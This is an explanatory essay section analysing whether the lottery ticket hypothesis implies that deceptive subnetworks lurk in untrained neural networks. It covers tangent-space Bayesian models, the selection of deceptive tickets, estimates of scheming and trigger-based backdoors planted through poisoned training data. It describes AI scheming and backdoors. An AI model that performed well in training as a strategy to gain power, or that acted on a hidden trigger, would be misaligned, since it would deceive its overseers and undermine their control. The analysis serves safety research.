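One can calculate that probability exactly for a simple prior. Suppose each entry of Δ comes independently from a bell curve centered on zero with variance σ², and each correct answer yᵢ includes bell-curve noise with variance s². Write gᵢ for ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀). After the training data, Bayes' rule gives each Δ a probability density proportional to

exp( −‖Δ‖²/2σ² − Σᵢ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ₀) − Δ·gᵢ]²/2s² )

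The exponent is quadratic in Δ, so the result is another bell curve, with some mean Δ̄. Every ticket's output is linear in Δ, which makes the average prediction over all tickets

f(x; θ₀) + Δ̄·∇f(x; θ₀)

The Bayesian average over the whole family of tickets gives exactly the same prediction as a single setting of the weights, the ticket with Δ = Δ̄. As the noise shrinks to zero, Δ̄ becomes the shortest Δ that fits every training example. Gradient descent on the squared error of the linear model, starting from Δ = 0, ends at the same point. In this model, the starting weights are the only source of randomness in the choice of ticket.

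A small example shows that gradient descent can fail to find a deceptive ticket even when the ticket fits the training data. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient of its output is (1, 0) for an ordinary input and (0.6, 0.8) for a rare trigger input. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the weights. Training must raise the ordinary output by 1, so Δ₁ must be 1, but Δ₂ can be anything. A ticket with Δ₂ = −7 fits the training data perfectly and lowers the output on the trigger by 5. It meets every condition in Demski's argument. But gradient descent changes only the first weight, so Δ₂ stays at zero and the output on the trigger rises by 0.6.

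The Bayesian average is also 0.6, because a ticket with Δ₂ = 7 is as probable as one with Δ₂ = −7. If σ is 1, each is about 44 billion times less probable than the ticket with Δ₂ = 0. A harmful behavior that required a smaller change would be more probable, but the average would still be 0.6. A network like this could be dangerous if 0.6 were the wrong response to the trigger, but that would be an ordinary failure to generalize and wouldn't require a hidden agent to prevail over other tickets.

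This is the account of ordinary training that comes closest to a true Bayesian mixture. The tickets compute different functions and stay fixed, while data change how much weight each one gets. But the tickets form a continuum, and any ticket is the average of two others on opposite sides of it, so there is no natural way to divide them into a few competing agents. The trained network also stores only Δ̄, so it doesn't record how much probability a particular deceptive ticket has left.

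### Where the approximation fails

The linear picture requires that the features inside the network barely change. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, each connected to the output by a weight of about 0.01. If every neuron changes by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1. The output can thus change a great deal while each neuron computes almost the same function as before. In the limit of infinite width, the neurons' functions don't change at all. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* objects that a detector for cars would then have to exist at initialization, which is extremely unlikely for anything so complex. (NTK stands for "neural tangent kernel", the mathematical tool for studying this limit, and GP for "Gaussian process".)

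The limit also depends on how one scales the weights. In *Tensor Programs IV*, Yang and Hu (2021) proved that the standard scaling has no infinite-width limit in which the network learns features, but that simple changes to the scaling allow one. Large width alone therefore doesn't force a network into the tangent space.

Vanessa Kosoy suggested testing Wentworth's proposal directly by finding the best solution in a random network's tangent space and comparing it with the result of ordinary training. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* cites an experiment of this kind. The tangent-space solution was less accurate by about 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet. Widening the networks narrowed the gap without closing it, and even on MNIST the weights took a substantially different path from the one the linear theory predicts. Wentworth had replied that useful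 features might be combinations of neurons, which could change even if single neurons didn't, but the experiment's results moved Wentworth moderately towards the critic's view.

*Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) attributes at least part of the lower accuracy of infinite-width models to weak optimizers such as SGD, and reports that a version of the infinite-width limit based on Adam-like training closes the gap with ordinary networks. So the accuracy figures alone don't establish that ordinary networks do better because their features change. Other evidence shows more directly that features do change, such as the waves that shift into alignment in modular addition. The set of available tickets changes along with the features, so the starting weights no longer determine it.

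### Is a deceiver there to be found?

Whether an ordinary subnetwork is present from the start depends on what counts as present. The existence theorems guarantee a mask for practically any small enough target network, including a deceptive one. Wentworth objected that pruning itself creates such a circuit. In the example of a circuit that recognizes dogs, Wentworth argued that training could pick it out only if some neuron in the full network already recognized dogs. A commenter asked why a single neuron should have to do this, when gradient descent could easily use a suitable combination of neurons. Wentworth accepted that something more general than one neuron might be enough, and thought the tangent space was the right criterion. Under either standard, a circuit that appears only after the other weights are removed does not count as present from the start.

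The second step of Demski's argument also assumes that the deceptive subnetwork already exists for T′ to find. Another commenter suggested that T′ might instead create the deception, much as brainwashing could make an ordinary person respond violently to a codeword. In that case, the "ticket" for the response is the ordinary person, who is harmless without the brainwashing. Demski agreed that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would relieve the concern, though it fits the tangent-space version less well.

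Frankle and colleagues showed that even ordinary winning tickets, which only have to train well, are hard to find in large networks before some dense training. Daniel Filan proposed a test of the conjecture that training picks out particular tickets. According to *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023), the conjecture would gain strong support if iterative magnitude pruning and mask searches on untrained weights selected almost the same subnetworks. A match seems unlikely for the networks Grosse and Backes tested, because even repeated pruning runs from the same starting weights produced very different masks.

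The size of a deceptive subnetwork is a further obstacle to the argument. Suppose a network has a trillion features, each of which outputs a random yes or no for every input. By luck, one of them will probably give the correct output on 40 particular inputs, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. Matching 41 would take twice as many features. Real random networks favor simple functions, so they may well contain edge detectors, as Wentworth granted. But Hubinger's definition of a deceiver requires an objective, a model of the training process and a plan that connects them, which together take far more than the 40 bits that luck could supply. In Solomonoff induction, a short program can make up for its length by running for a very long time. A network with a fixed number of layers can't do this in a single pass, so a deceiver that could be written as a short program may need a large subnetwork.

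### Would training select it?

Demski's last step is that nothing about T rules out a deceptive subnetwork that performs well. But T doesn't favor it over an equally accurate honest one. The commenter who gave the brainwashing example also suggested that honest tickets might outnumber the deceptive ones, so that the network as a whole would behave well. Demski thought this could work if the mathematics worked out, but added that a safety method designed for networks with no deception at all would still start from a false assumption.

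The effect of a small deceptive share depends on how training combines or selects candidates. Suppose deceptive candidates have a millionth of the weight among those that fit the data. If the network averages all the candidates, the deceptive ones can change the probability of any response by at most a millionth. If training instead picks one candidate at random, as in Wentworth's account, about one run in a million ends with a fully deceptive network. Kokotajlo's worry concerns this second case. In the gradient descent model of Barzdukas and colleagues, a tie in reward increases the lead of whichever policy started ahead, so a deceptive minority would shrink even if it made no mistakes.

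In another reply to Demski, a commenter argued that a tiny amount of deception would bring no benefit, because a model has to be fairly good at lying before lying lowers its loss. Until then, small updates could reduce the loss without making the model more deceptive. Demski accepted that this depends on the training process and maintained only that safety arguments have to address it.

### A circuit with no influence

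Suppose the network's output is r(x) + c·h(x), where h(x) is the output of a hidden circuit, c is the weight that connects it to the network's output, and r(x) comes from everything else. Let e(x) be the correct answer minus the network's answer. With squared error, gradient descent changes the connecting weight and any weight θ inside the circuit at rates proportional to the following averages over the training examples:

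- for c, the average of e(x)·h(x)
- for θ, the average of e(x)·c·∂h(x)/∂θ

If c is zero, the circuit doesn't affect the output and the second rate is zero, so training doesn't improve anything inside the circuit. The first rate can still be nonzero. If h(x) already tracks the network's errors, c grows and the circuit starts to affect the output. Training can therefore connect a finished circuit that had no influence, but an incomplete circuit has to be connected before training can finish it.

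Wentworth argued similarly about the subnetworks that masks reveal. While the other weights are in place, none of the subnetwork's neurons correlates with the presence of a dog, so nothing leads SGD to strengthen them for recognizing dogs.

A harmful response to a trigger is even less likely to develop. If it never activates on the data in T, then h(x) is zero on every training example, and so is the rate for c. Its internal weights also get no gradient as long as small changes to them leave h(x) at zero. The loss therefore neither strengthens nor removes the response, and this part of Demski's fourth step is correct. But weight decay would slowly shrink any weights that only this response used, and training would alter any that it shared with useful circuits. A random circuit that never activates during training therefore can't develop into a competent agent.

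### A head start

Demski's argument is stronger if the deceptive candidate doesn't have to be complete at the start. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* uses an example from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, to show how this could work. In a language model, an induction circuit continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. It needs two attention heads, and neither lowers the loss without the other. But if some head happens to attend vaguely to earlier words from the start, a second head that builds on it is already slightly useful, and training can improve both. Each improvement in one makes the other more useful, so a small early lead can grow quickly, as it did for the waves in modular addition.

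So a network could have a "winner" from the start without containing a solution. This favors deception only if the unfinished deceiver is more useful on T than its unfinished rivals. Its most useful parts are likely to be knowledge of the world and the ability to plan, which an honest model also needs. Demski's essay suggests how these could still lead to deception. If a model already represents some goal of its own, training can improve its score by adding to its knowledge instead of correcting the goal. The model may eventually know enough to cooperate in order to further that goal.

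In that story, training builds the deception, and the starting weights supply at most a tendency towards one goal or another. Deception that arises this way can still be a serious risk. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives a subjective probability of about 25% that a goal-directed and somewhat better-than-human model, trained by ordinary methods on varied long-term tasks, would perform well in training partly as a strategy for gaining power later. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton puts the chance that deceptive alignment emerges by default in transformative AI at less than 1%. Both estimates concern the trained model, and neither requires a deceiver in the random starting weights, so refuting the lottery ticket version would not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

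### Planted backdoors

Backdoor attacks, which the writer Gwern pointed out to Demski, are a real example of the process T′. In these attacks, someone poisons the training data by adding examples that pair a trigger with a chosen response. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small sticker and the response a wrong label. The trained network classifies images normally unless they contain the sticker.

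Pruning can sometimes separate such a backdoor from the rest of the network. In *Quarantine*, Chen and colleagues (2022) pruned image classifiers to isolate sparse subnetworks that kept the backdoor but could no longer classify ordinary images. This is evidence that a harmful behavior can be partly separable from the rest of a trained network. Most experiments on competing solutions have not found this much separation.

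But the network learned that behavior from the attacker's examples. These examples activate the backdoor during training and reward the attacker's chosen response, so the weights that produce the response receive a gradient from the beginning. T contains no such examples. Finding the subnetwork after training with T′ therefore doesn't show that it worked before that training, or that T would have strengthened it.

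A fairer test would train two copies of one untrained network, one on poisoned data and one on clean data, then apply the poisoned copy's mask to the untrained network and the clean copy. If the mask produced the trigger response in the untrained network, part of the backdoor would have been there from the start. If it also did so in the clean copy, T would have preserved that part. Searching for a new mask in either network would be much less informative, because a search that uses examples of the trigger can put the backdoor into the mask.
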